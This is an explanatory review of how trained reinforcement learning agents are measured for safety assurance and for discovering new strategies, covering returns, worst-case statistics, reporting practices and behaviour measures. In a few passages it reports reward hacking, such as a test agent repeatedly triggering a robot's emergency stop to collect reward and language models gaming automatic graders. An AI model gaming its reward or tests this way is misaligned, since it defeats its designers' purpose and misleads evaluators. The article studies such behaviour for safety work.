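# Measuring the Behaviour of Trained Reinforcement Learning Agents for Safety Assurance and the Discovery of New Strategies

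## Reinforcement learning, behaviour and safety assurance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method to train controllers for robots and vehicles, programs that play board and video games, and language models. They usually judge a trained agent by its average reward. That average does not show how the agent earns its reward, which anyone deciding whether a robot may drive among people needs to know.

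Safety engineers measure the behaviour of trained agents to get evidence that the agents will rarely do harm. Researchers also measure it to learn whether an agent has found a way of doing its task that nobody had thought of.

### The training loop

Training repeats one cycle. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a set of distance readings, and chooses an action. The environment changes, partly because of that action, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, a number that the designer's formula computes from what just happened. The policy, usually written $\pi$, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current systems it is a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Some policies always give the same action for the same observation, while others give each action a probability and draw one according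 to those probabilities.

An agent's observation rarely contains everything that matters for choosing an action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door may occur in many places, and the right action may be different in each.

An episode is one run of the agent from a starting situation to an end, such as arrival, a crash or a time limit. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards in that episode. The return is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. If an episode has $T$ steps and the agent receives the rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_{T-1}$, the return is

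$$G_0 = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17.

The return varies from one episode to the next, because starting situations differ, sensors are noisy and the policy itself may draw actions at random. Training therefore aims at the expected discounted return,

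$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

which is the average over all the trajectories that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The learning algorithm runs many episodes and shifts the weights after each batch, so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. At some point the developer stops and freezes the weights. Tests after that point concern the frozen policy. Further training makes a different policy, and the old test results may not hold for it.

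### A delivery robot

A wheeled robot that carries parcels across the ground floor of a hospital must reach its goal without hitting anyone. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar machine, Starship's delivery robot, among its examples of autonomous robots in use today. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated goods vehicle that steers using range sensors and sets the speeds of its two wheels.

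The hospital robot works in much the same way. Every half second it reads the distances to whatever surrounds it and the direction of the goal, and its policy sets the wheel speeds. Each delivery is one episode. An episode's configuration consists of the settings that determine it: where the robot starts, where it must go, how many people are present and how they walk. A failure is an outcome the tester has defined in advance as unacceptable, in this case contact between the moving robot and a person.

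Even this simple definition needs care. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, simulated a robot that carries parts around a factory floor. They did not count contact when a worker walked into the stationary robot or ran into the moving robot from behind, reasoning that neither case shows a fault in the robot. The second exclusion is debatable in a hospital, where a robot that brakes sharply in front of a patient could be partly to blame for the collision.

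### Behaviour, performance and failure

Writers on reinforcement learning use "behaviour" loosely. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, titles a section "Policies: The Behavior of an Agent", which equates behaviour with the whole policy. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose a narrower sense that is more useful for measurement. They draw on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that to be a smoker is to be disposed to fill, light and draw on a pipe in certain conditions. Similarly, they define a behaviour as a tendency to take certain actions in certain situations. It recurs across episodes, comes in degrees and has a limited scope.

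Their example is of warehouse robots that "play chicken", driving at each other fast and swerving at the last moment. The robots do this in separate incidents, which vary in frequency and speed, and only when something is in their way. The behaviour does not depend on how well they stack boxes. The hospital robot might similarly fail to slow down when a person is within a metre. A tester could measure this habit by averaging, over many such situations, the probability that the policy does not slow down. Rachum and colleagues call any function that assigns a policy a number of this kind a behaviour measure.

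A fault in an agent's behaviour often cannot be detected from a single action. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that answers a tenth of all requests with the same song, "The Final Countdown". No single recommendation is wrong, so the fault is visible only across many requests.

Behaviour also differs from outcome. Whether a delivery robot hits someone in a corridor depends on the people there as well as on the robot. A robot that habitually passes people at speed may complete a thousand deliveries without touching anyone because people jump aside, and one that always slows down for people may still hit someone its sensors missed. Measuring behaviour can expose a dangerous habit before anyone gets hurt, whereas counting failures only measures the harm that occurred under the test conditions.

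A third concept is performance, which is how well the agent does its task, measured by its return, arrival rate or delivery time. Performance can improve while safety gets worse, as in a training run that Rachum and colleagues describe. Their agent drove a simulated car on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles ahead of it. At each timestep it received a reward of up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, and the penalty for a collision was 1. In the first million timesteps the agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37, then to 0.85 by four million timesteps. The agent then learned to speed up. It crashed more often, but the reward for the extra speed outweighed the penalties.

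### What an assurance claim states

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators in aviation, rail and several other industries often require one before they grant approval. The argument rests on claims that evidence could support or refute, and "the robot is safe" is too vague to be one of them. A usable claim states the hazard, the operating domain, the failure probability the system's makers will tolerate, and the confidence the evidence gives.

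Before testing a system, engineers look for hazards, or sources of harm, by asking how each part of what it does could go wrong. Imrie and colleagues did this for their goods vehicle and concluded that about 20 timesteps in the unsafe zones of its environment could put the cargo at substantial risk, and that a collision would endanger the workers sent to recover the vehicle. They then required the vehicle to arrive before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6, to spend no more than 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone, and to collide with a probability of no more than 0.1. The second requirement doesn't include a probability, and the developers' test compared it with an average of 15.94 time units per mission, so many individual missions could still have exceeded the limit.

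The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the hospital robot, it might cover dry floors, normal lighting and people on foot or in wheelchairs, and exclude ramps and evacuations. The probability of failure also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the robot hits someone once in 100,000 deliveries through quiet corridors and once in 1,000 through a crowded lobby. If 1% of deliveries cross the lobby, the overall rate is about one in 50,000. If 20% do, the rate for the same robot in the same operating domain is about one in 4,800.

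Tests can't determine how much failure to tolerate, because that is a judgement about harm. Suppose the limit for the hospital robot is one collision in 10,000 deliveries. At 200 deliveries a day, a robot exactly at that limit would hit somebody about every 50 days, so a hospital might well insist on a stricter limit, at least for collisions that could cause injury.

Safety claims are stated with a confidence level because a robot can pass a finite set of tests by luck. A claim made with 95% confidence comes from a procedure that would pass a robot worse than the limit at most 5% of the time. The probability that the robot is within the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before testing.

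The full claim for the hospital robot is then that, with 95% confidence, the frozen policy's probability of hitting a person is at most one in 10,000 per delivery, for deliveries drawn from the stated mix of conditions. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes estimating such a probability as an important step in certifying safety-critical systems. A safety case also needs, among other things, reasons to think that the list of hazards is complete and that the stated mix of conditions resembles the real hospital.

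### Why learned policies are hard to assure

For conventional safety-critical software, engineers trace each written requirement through the design to the code and its tests. An inspector can then ask which requirement a given line of code serves. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that in aviation, code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly. Training sets the value of each weight in a neural network, so nobody can trace a weight to a written requirement.

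In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) put the question "Where Are the Requirements for Machine Learning?" beside a diagram of the usual development process. They warned that a learned system might react unexpectedly to a moderately rare case missing from its training, and that people's sense of what is "almost the same" does not necessarily predict how the system will respond. For example, a nurse pushing an empty bed looks to a human driver much like a nurse pushing an occupied one, but a learned policy might respond to them differently.

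The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise accepts in its concept paper on machine learning that requirements-based methods need significant changes for components that learn. Zietsman adds that a system which samples its outputs may respond differently to identical inputs, so a tester cannot simply repeat a test. This matters less for many robots, because a frozen policy that always takes its highest-rated action is repeatable in a simulator, but its weights are still not derived from requirements.

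A tester can check an image classifier's answers against correct labels, one picture at a time, but there are no such labels for the individual steps a reinforcement learning agent takes during a delivery. For example, driving towards a person ten metres away is harmless if the robot brakes at five metres. Imrie and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge safety over sequences of steps, since they usually do not know in advance which action is safe in which state.

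Then there is the reward, which is the only statement of the designer's wishes that the training uses, and which is a proxy for them. Suppose the hospital robot earns 1 for arriving and loses 1 for hitting someone, that either event ends the episode, and that $\gamma = 0.99$. A cautious policy always arrives after 60 steps, so its expected return is $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$. A hasty policy arrives after 40 steps in 98% of deliveries and hits someone at step 20 in the other 2%. Its expected return is

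$$0.98 \times 0.99^{40} - 0.02 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 0.64 .$$

Training that maximises this reward will favour the hasty policy, which hits somebody once in 50 deliveries. A collision penalty of 7 would reverse the ranking. But if the hasty policy hit someone only once in 1,000 deliveries, still ten times the tolerated rate, the penalty would have to be about 150. Nothing in the reward formula corresponds directly to the limit in the safety claim, so a designer who picks a penalty that sounds severe can't be sure of meeting that limit.

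A reward can also leave something out altogether. Imrie and colleagues point out that their vehicle might learn to always drive in reverse, which would earn full reward but could be dangerous, depending on how it carries its load. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

### Assurance and discovery

Driving in reverse might also be a good idea, if the vehicle handles better that way and the load is secure. An unexpected strategy may be a defect or an advance, and often nobody can tell which without examining it closely. The search for dangerous behaviour and the search for new strategies therefore share most of their methods.

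The factory study by Huck and colleagues produced one strategy of each sort. The learning agent acted as the tester. It controlled a simulated worker and earned reward for creating risky situations around a conventionally controlled robot. In one case, the agent steered the worker through a gap between the fields of the robot's laser scanners, causing a collision. This exposed a real flaw in the robot's protection, which was the purpose of the test. In other runs, where rewards added up over time, the worker repeatedly stepped in front of the robot to trigger an emergency stop, then stepped back so that the robot would restart, until time ran out. The agent collected a high reward without finding a collision. When the researchers rewarded only the single riskiest moment of each run, they no longer saw this behaviour.

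Safety assurance needs more evidence than the discovery of new strategies. One trajectory is enough to prove that a strategy exists or that a failure can happen, but showing that failures are rare takes either a great many trajectories or a proof that covers all of them. A method can therefore be excellent at discovery and contribute little to a safety certificate.

Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, treat sampling, formal methods and monitoring during operation as parts of one framework. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the evidence comes in these main kinds:

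- measurements of how strongly a policy shows a given behaviour, and groupings of its trajectories by type
- random tests, which estimate how often failures occur
- automated searches for configurations that make the agent fail
- opponents trained to defeat one particular agent
- mathematical proofs about the policy's network and its surroundings
- physical trials and records of machines in service
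- case reports of strategies that surprised their designers
- transcripts of what language-model agents wrote and did

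## What an average score leaves unknown

Suppose two programs each repair a fault in a developer's code, and the developer accepts any repair that passes all the tests. One program corrects the mistake in the algorithm. The other leaves the mistake in place and adds special cases that give the right answers for the tested inputs. Both repairs pass every test and so get the same score. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) use this example in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* to explain equifinality, a term from the behavioural sciences for reaching the same end by different routes.

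They then state the problem formally. Let $M$ be the metric that scores a policy and $\phi$ a property that somebody cares about, such as robustness. If there are two policies with

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B),$$

then $M$ does not identify $\phi$, because nobody can work out the property from the score. Cherep and colleagues define a behavioural test as a further function $B$, computed from the agent's trajectories, whose value differs between two such policies. For the code repairs, $B$ might be the size of the edit or the complexity of the added code.

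Read literally, the definition is hard to satisfy. Among policies with equal scores, the value of $B$ must determine $\phi$ completely, but a tester with finitely many trajectories can only estimate $B$. An average score, however, can easily fail to identify a property, because countless policies share any given average. The argument matters in practice only if training actually produces policies that score alike but differ in important ways.

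### The worst one per cent

Take two policies for the hospital delivery robot. Policy A earns a return of 100 on every delivery. Policy B earns 101 on 99% of deliveries and 1 on the rest, so its average is

$$0.99 \times 101 + 0.01 \times 1 = 100 .$$

The averages are equal, but in the worst 1% of deliveries policy A still earns 100 and policy B earns 1.

Conditional value at risk is the average over a chosen worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, took it over from finance and defined it as

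$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right],$$

where $X$ is the return and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$, the value at risk, is the return that marks off the lowest fraction $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the formula gives 100 for policy A and 1 for policy B.

The formula can fail when many episodes have the same return. With $\alpha = 0.05$, policy B's value at risk is 101. Every episode satisfies $X \le 101$, so the formula gives the ordinary mean of 100. A tester wants the mean of the worst five deliveries in a hundred, which is $(1 + 4 \times 101)/5 = 81$.

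The choice of $\alpha$ can also hide a failure. Suppose policy C earns 101 except on one delivery in 10,000, when it hits someone and earns 1. Its worst 1% of deliveries contain one collision for every 99 good deliveries, and average $(1 + 99 \times 101)/100 = 100$. Policy C therefore equals policy A on this measure and has a higher mean, 100.99, although policy A never hits anyone. A tester also can't learn the collision rate from low returns without counting collisions, since a return of 1 could come from a collision or from a flat battery.

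### Training runs, episodes and configurations

A published average often merges three kinds of variation. Training is partly random, so repeating it with a new seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, produces a different policy. The return of one policy varies between episodes even in the same configuration. And some configurations are harder than others. If $G$ is the return, $S$ the training run and $C$ the configuration, the total variance splits into

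$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[G \mid S])}_{\text{training runs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[G \mid S, C] \mid S)]}_{\text{configurations}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid S, C)]}_{\text{episodes}} .$$

Suppose engineers train the hospital robot ten times and find an average of one collision per 1,000 deliveries. All ten policies might collide at that rate, or nine might never collide and the tenth might collide once in 100 deliveries. The hospital will install only one policy, so it needs to know that policy's own rate. A policy that collides once in 1,000 deliveries might be equally likely to collide everywhere, or it might collide only at a blind corner that 1% of deliveries pass, on one trip in ten.

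Training runs can differ widely even on toy problems. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a widely used algorithm, on a task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. The mean return was about −425, but the most likely result was about −450, and some agents reached −250. On another task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of runs ended very badly. An experimenter who does ten runs has about a 60% chance of seeing none of these ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and will then overestimate the algorithm's performance and think it consistent. In a task with a cliff, a few agents learned to jump off it at the start of every episode.

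To measure how much returns vary between episodes, Chan and colleagues recommend running the frozen policy many times and reporting the spread of its returns and their conditional value at risk. They used these measures, and others taken during training, to rank five algorithms on simulated control tasks and four DQN variants on 60 Atari games. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) also compares policies by the whole distribution of their episode returns.

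An average can also hide how close a policy is to failing. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies from three algorithms, applied 1,000 different single training updates to each, and ran every updated policy. Policies with similar mean returns differed widely in how often an update made them fail. For some, up to about 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its usual level. In one pair of policies for a hopping robot, the one with a fast, curved gait failed more often after updates than the one that hopped upright, though their returns were similar. The failing robots usually moved just like the successful ones until a sudden misstep. A hospital that freezes its policy will never apply such an update, but Rahn and colleagues suggest that the steadier policies might also cope better with disturbances in use. Their experiments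 did not test this.

The choice of test configurations can change which method looks best. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compares six ways of controlling traffic lights on 164 intersections modelled on Salt Lake City, weighting each type of intersection by how common it is. Scores are average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed timetable, which scores 1, so lower is better. The learning method IPPO scored 0.84 on the single intersection of an existing benchmark. Over the whole set it scored 1.7, the worst of the six, and both conventional controllers, one of them a tuned fixed timetable, beat all four learned ones. The researchers trained a new policy for each intersection, so the result concerns the training method and does not show how one frozen policy would perform at unfamiliar intersections.

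### How researchers report results

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that researchers typically trained an algorithm only three to ten times per task. To measure the effect, they trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. The median score, which researchers usually reported on this benchmark, needed about 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. One algorithm, CURL, had appeared to beat another, DER, largely because its developers had used a more generous scoring procedure. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated both the same way, DER scored higher.

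"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single number, and a curve that shows, for each score, the fraction of runs that exceed it. The range comes from bootstrapping, which means resampling the runs many times and recording how much the result varies. To summarise scores across many tasks, the paper recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

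Patterson and colleagues warn that the interquartile mean can remove the runs that show an algorithm's faults. In PuddleWorld, it would discard every agent that failed, roughly 5% of the total. They consider it most useful for comparing algorithms over many tasks, where a few trivial or impossible games would otherwise distort the average. It is poorly suited to safety assurance because it drops the worst quarter of runs, where failures would appear.

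Readers easily confuse confidence intervals with tolerance intervals. A confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, because it describes how well the experimenter knows the mean. A tolerance interval covers a stated share of agents, say 90%, and does not shrink to zero, because the agents themselves differ. A buyer who will receive one trained robot learns more from the tolerance interval.

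Researchers have adopted some of this advice. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives 95% intervals and describes small numbers of seeds as common in practice. It multiplies the standard error by 1.96, the usual multiplier for large samples. Patterson and colleagues point out that the multiplier for three runs is 4.303, so using 1.96 would make an interval from three runs less than half as wide as it should be.

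Even a correctly computed interval can mislead when there are few runs. *CRAX* (2026), which presents a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained agents with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree and produced a narrow interval, which the next 17 runs contradicted. Its main results use ten seeds. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) puts the minimum for trustworthy bootstrap intervals at 100 seeds per algorithm and task, which takes 20 to 50 times the usual amount of computation.

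*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, defends using one seed for a quantity averaged over many prompts, but not for claims that training improved a model or was stable. That distinction is sound, and a similar one applies in safety assurance. Training with more seeds improves our understanding of the algorithm, but a safety claim concerns one frozen policy, so the evidence has to come from many episodes and configurations of that policy.

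### Similar returns from different controllers

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) limited simulated robots to applying full force in one direction or the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. An ordinary learned controller can apply any force between those two limits. They built this restriction into four learning algorithms and trained each version with four seeds on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark in which simulated bodies must walk, run, spin objects or balance poles.

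The crude controllers generally matched the ordinary ones on return. They did worse on a pole-balancing task whose reward penalises large actions, and in a few other combinations of algorithm and task. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the ordinary controllers had also learned to apply mostly forces near the limits, although they could apply any force in between.

Control theory explains why. Let $s$ be the state of the robot, $a$ an action between −1 and 1, $r(s)$ the reward for the state and $c(a)$ the cost of the action, and let the state change at the rate $f(s) + g(s)a$. At each moment the best action maximises

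$$H = r(s) - c(a) + p^{\top}\left(f(s) + g(s)a\right),$$

where $p$ expresses how much a small change of state is worth for the future. If actions cost nothing, $a$ appears only in the term $p^{\top}g(s)\,a$. That term is a straight line in $a$, so its maximum lies at −1 or 1 unless the slope is exactly zero. A cost proportional to $a^2$ bends the line, and intermediate actions can then be best.

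Constant switching between extremes wears out a real robot's parts and can make it unstable, but the simulated return did not penalise wear. Seyde and colleagues also tested the controllers with delayed, noisy and stuck sensors. The two kinds earned similar returns under these harder conditions, so the difference between them was visible in their actions but not in their returns. The controllers were not run on hardware, so the damage is inferred.

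He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, report an example with more closely matched scores. They used several variants of one algorithm to train a simulated dog to stand. Four variants had mean returns between 464 and 484, yet the share of actions within 5% of a limit ranged from 0.2% to 45.6%. They used only three seeds per variant and make no general claims about the returns, which varied more between seeds than between these four variants. The difference in the share of actions near a limit is far too large to dismiss as variation between seeds.

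Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the sensors from the controller. Each joint followed a wave,

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i ,$$

where $q_i$ is the desired position of joint $i$, and $a_i$, $\varphi_i$ and $b_i$ set the size, timing and centre of its swing. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed in one half of the cycle and at another in the other half. An automatic search tuned these few numbers. The robot then repeated the same movement whatever happened to it.

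On five simulated walking, hopping and swimming tasks, with ten seeds each, the waves performed about as well as the learning algorithm PPO and better than DDPG, another learning algorithm. SAC, the strongest algorithm in the comparison, scored two to four times as high as the waves on four of the tasks. On the half-cheetah, for example, SAC averaged 10,538 and the waves 2,400. The waves scored higher than SAC only on the swimming task, by 356 to 240.

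Raffin and colleagues then corrupted a single sensor reading with noise, a constant zero or a constant large value. SAC's performance fell rapidly, while the waves, which use no sensors, were unaffected. Random pushes did affect the waves, because a robot that senses nothing cannot correct its balance. When they retrained SAC with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the reading and became much more robust, so the original weakness came from the training conditions rather than SAC itself.

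They also ran both controllers on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat. In simulation, SAC had reached 0.81 metres per second and the waves 0.55, but on the real robot SAC reached only 0.04 and the waves 0.36. SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands that the simulated joints could follow and the real ones could not. The simulated speeds therefore gave the wrong ranking, and an engineer who inspected the commands would have had reason to expect SAC to do badly on the robot. The researchers deliberately left out the usual measures for preparing a policy for hardware, so SAC might still work there with them.

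### Better rewards, more scores, or outcomes alone

A designer who learns of such a fault can change the reward. Seyde and colleagues penalised the walker and quadruped for large or abrupt actions, and both robots moved more smoothly. However, their robustness improved only slightly, and the quadruped scored lower on the original reward. In tasks where rewards were rare, the penalty stopped the ordinary controllers from exploring at all, because doing little was the surest way to avoid it. Changing the reward works when the designer already knows the fault, can express it in a formula and can accept the side effects.

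Changing the reward leaves the new average with the same weakness as the old one. As with the hasty delivery policy, a heavier penalty only lowers the collision rate at which a risky policy can match a safe one. If each collision lowers the score by a further 9,900, policy B falls far below policy A, but policy C averages 100, the same as policy A. Reward hacking also remains possible, as has happened with language models trained on automatic graders. Cherep and colleagues add that even when a reward trains good behaviour, an evaluator cannot tell from the reward how the agent produces that behaviour or whether it will persist in new surroundings.

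It is better to keep several scores side by side. Mean return, collision rate and delivery time together would distinguish policies A, B and C, and a regulator could set a limit for each. Merging the scores again loses much of this benefit. Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight algorithms that set lockdowns and vaccination drives in a simulated epidemic. Because mean rewards were often close, they combined rankings on measures such as reward, the range of situations explored in training, and how often a test run ended in the best state. In one experiment, the overall winner ended in the best state in 35% of test runs, while the runner-up did so in all of them. The winner ranked first because it had explored more widely, which might not matter to a health ministry.

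Even several separate average scores do not fully determine how a robot behaves. Suppose a delivery could unfold in $N$ distinguishable ways. Each average score fixes one weighted sum of the $N$ probabilities, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so $k$ averages generally leave $N - 1 - k$ independent ways to shift probability without changing any score. The robot and its surroundings rule out many of these shifts, but $N$ is enormous and $k$ is perhaps ten. For example, two robots could match on return, delivery time and collision rate while one hits people of every kind and the other hits only people in wheelchairs. A score for collisions with people in wheelchairs would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to think of measuring it. Cherep and colleagues likewise argue that turning a property into an objective requires someone to have identified it and found a way to measure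 it.

Behavioural tests have the same limit, since they also return a finite set of values for properties that someone chose in advance. Keeping the trajectories is more useful in practice, because an investigator who later suspects a problem with wheelchairs can search the recordings, but cannot recover the answer from a table of averages.

One can also reply that outcomes are what matter. Cherep and colleagues accept much of this. They credit competitive benchmarks with driving much of the progress in machine learning, cite Hardt (2025) for the case in favour of benchmarks, and recommend them wherever the metric measures the property of interest. A chess program that wins within the rules has done what its designers asked, even if its moves are odd. The hospital's safety claim is also about an outcome, since patients care whether the robot hits them, not how its policy avoids hitting them.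 Engineers could establish that claim without a theory of the robot's habits if they could count collisions over enough deliveries under real conditions.

In practice, outcomes alone can rarely show that an agent is safe. Collisions at the tolerated rate are too rare to count reliably in a short trial, and test conditions differ from those of use, as the walking speeds of Raffin's robot showed. Measuring a robot's habits can fill part of this gap, provided that those habits predict harm. Outcomes alone are even less useful for finding new strategies, because a gait that nobody has seen before may score exactly as well as a familiar one, and a researcher who reads only the scores will miss it.

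## Measuring and grouping the behaviour of a trained agent

Researchers who suspect that an agent has a particular habit can define it as a formula and calculate its strength. To find habits that nobody suspects, they collect many trajectories, group similar ones and look at what each group has in common. In both cases they have to decide which situations to examine and which differences count, and the results can depend heavily on those decisions.

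### Turning a habit into a number

Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour measure as any function

$$m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies and $\mathbb{R}$ the real numbers. A larger value means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The definition fits the four properties of behaviour that they draw from Ryle: it consists of actions, recurs, comes in degrees and has a limited scope.

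Suppose a tester wants to know whether the hospital delivery robot speeds up near people. The tester collects $n$ observations, $o_1$ to $o_n$, in which a person is within a metre of the robot, and keeps this set fixed. A suitable measure is

$$m(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(\text{accelerate} \mid o_i),$$

where $\pi(\text{accelerate} \mid o_i)$ is the probability that the policy raises the robot's speed when it receives observation $o_i$. If the policy always gives the same action for the same observation, each probability is 0 or 1, and $m$ is the share of observations on which the robot speeds up. With 200 observations and 12 such cases, $m = 0.06$.

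The calculation needs only the policy and the stored observations, and it ignores what happens after the robot accelerates. Rachum and colleagues see three advantages in this: the tester does not have to simulate any episodes, chance events in those episodes add no noise, and the measure can be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter it. An investigator could then look for the origin of a habit in the training data, because any recorded training step that pushed the weights in a direction that raises $m$ contributed to the habit. Rachum and colleagues describe how to adapt an existing method to do this. They also outline two other adaptations, one to measure how much each feature of the observation contributes to a habit and one to find the smallest change to the policy that would bring the habit to a chosen level. They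 did not implement any of the three.

The measure deliberately leaves out consequences. The definition would also admit the robot's collision rate, because the policy determines that rate once the environment is fixed. In the 12 cases of acceleration, the robot might be clearing a doorway to let a bed through or driving at a child, and the measure would be the same. The measure also does not reflect how often the robot gets close to people. A policy with $m = 0.5$ that normally keeps two metres from everyone could be safer than one with $m = 0.06$ that brushes past people all day. A tester who wants to use the measure in a safety case also needs to show that the habit leads to collisions or near misses.

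Selecting observations also reintroduces some of the noise that the method avoids elsewhere. If the 200 observations are an independent sample of close encounters, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94 / 200} \approx 0.017$, so the true share could plausibly lie between 3% and 9%. Observations taken half a second apart resemble each other, so 200 observations from 20 encounters would give an even less precise estimate.

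Rachum and colleagues built a measure of this kind for their simulated highway. They picked by hand six observations in which the agent changed lanes or sped up and then crashed within two timesteps, and averaged the probabilities of those fatal actions. They present the measure only as a proof of concept and acknowledge that choosing observations well is difficult. For example, if one driver starts to overtake when the car ahead is 20 metres away and another waits until it is 10 metres away, a measure based on the 20-metre scene would wrongly suggest that the second driver seldom overtakes. A policy may also respond arbitrarily to situations it never encounters, and a single action cannot represent a manoeuvre such as overtaking, which takes several actions in sequence.

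A variant of the method compares two observations directly:

$$m(\pi) = \pi(a \mid o_P) - \pi(a \mid o_Q).$$

For the hospital robot, $o_P$ could show a person in a wheelchair and $o_Q$ the same scene with the person on foot. If the difference for accelerating is positive over many such pairs, the robot speeds up more readily near wheelchairs. These pairs give stronger evidence about causes than an average over recorded encounters, because nothing else differs within a pair. However, the edited observations must look like something the robot's sensors could produce.

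### Distance between two policies

A tester may also want to know how much two policies differ overall, without naming any habit. Stork, Zaefferer and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat an agent's behaviour as the list of actions it would take in a fixed list of states $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Where actions are whole numbers on a scale, they define the distance between agents $A$ and $A'$ as

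$$d(A, A') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \pi_A(s_i) - \pi_{A'}(s_i) \right| .$$

They tried the idea on a small maze with 22 positions and four routes to the goal. An agent lost a little reward for each move and more for hitting a wall or turning back. An evolutionary search produced about 48,000 agents, and they kept the 43 that followed different paths. The best agent and the agent ranked third both reached the goal, by different routes, and the distance between the two agents was 8. The agent ranked tenth was only 1 away from the best. It would have made the same move at every position but one, where it ran into a wall.

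Two agents can therefore be a small distance apart and still differ in a decisive way. If the hospital's supplier retrains the robot and finds that it acts as before in 99.9% of recorded situations, the remaining 0.1% could include the approach to a blind corner. A large distance doesn't prove that an agent is faulty either, since the agent ranked third simply took a different route. Some of its eight differences from the best agent were at positions that at least one of the two never reached. Even the best agent would have walked into a wall from certain positions off its route, where training had given it no reason to act sensibly.

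The distance also depends on the states used for the comparison. Stork and colleagues showed this with a cart that must swing up a pendulum and balance it. They compared the best of 3,648 agents with the one ranked 1,000th, using three sets of states:

| States taken from the trajectories of | Share of states in which the two agents acted differently |
|---|---|
| the best agent | 33% |
| the agent ranked 2,000th | 24% |
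| the agent ranked 3,500th | 4% |

In the best agent's trajectories, the pendulum was sometimes upright and just beginning to fall. In those states, the best agent steered against the fall, while the agent ranked 1,000th made it worse. The agent ranked 3,500th apparently drove its cart straight to the end of the track, so its short episodes contained no such states. In the states from those episodes, the best agent and the agent ranked 1,000th behaved almost identically.

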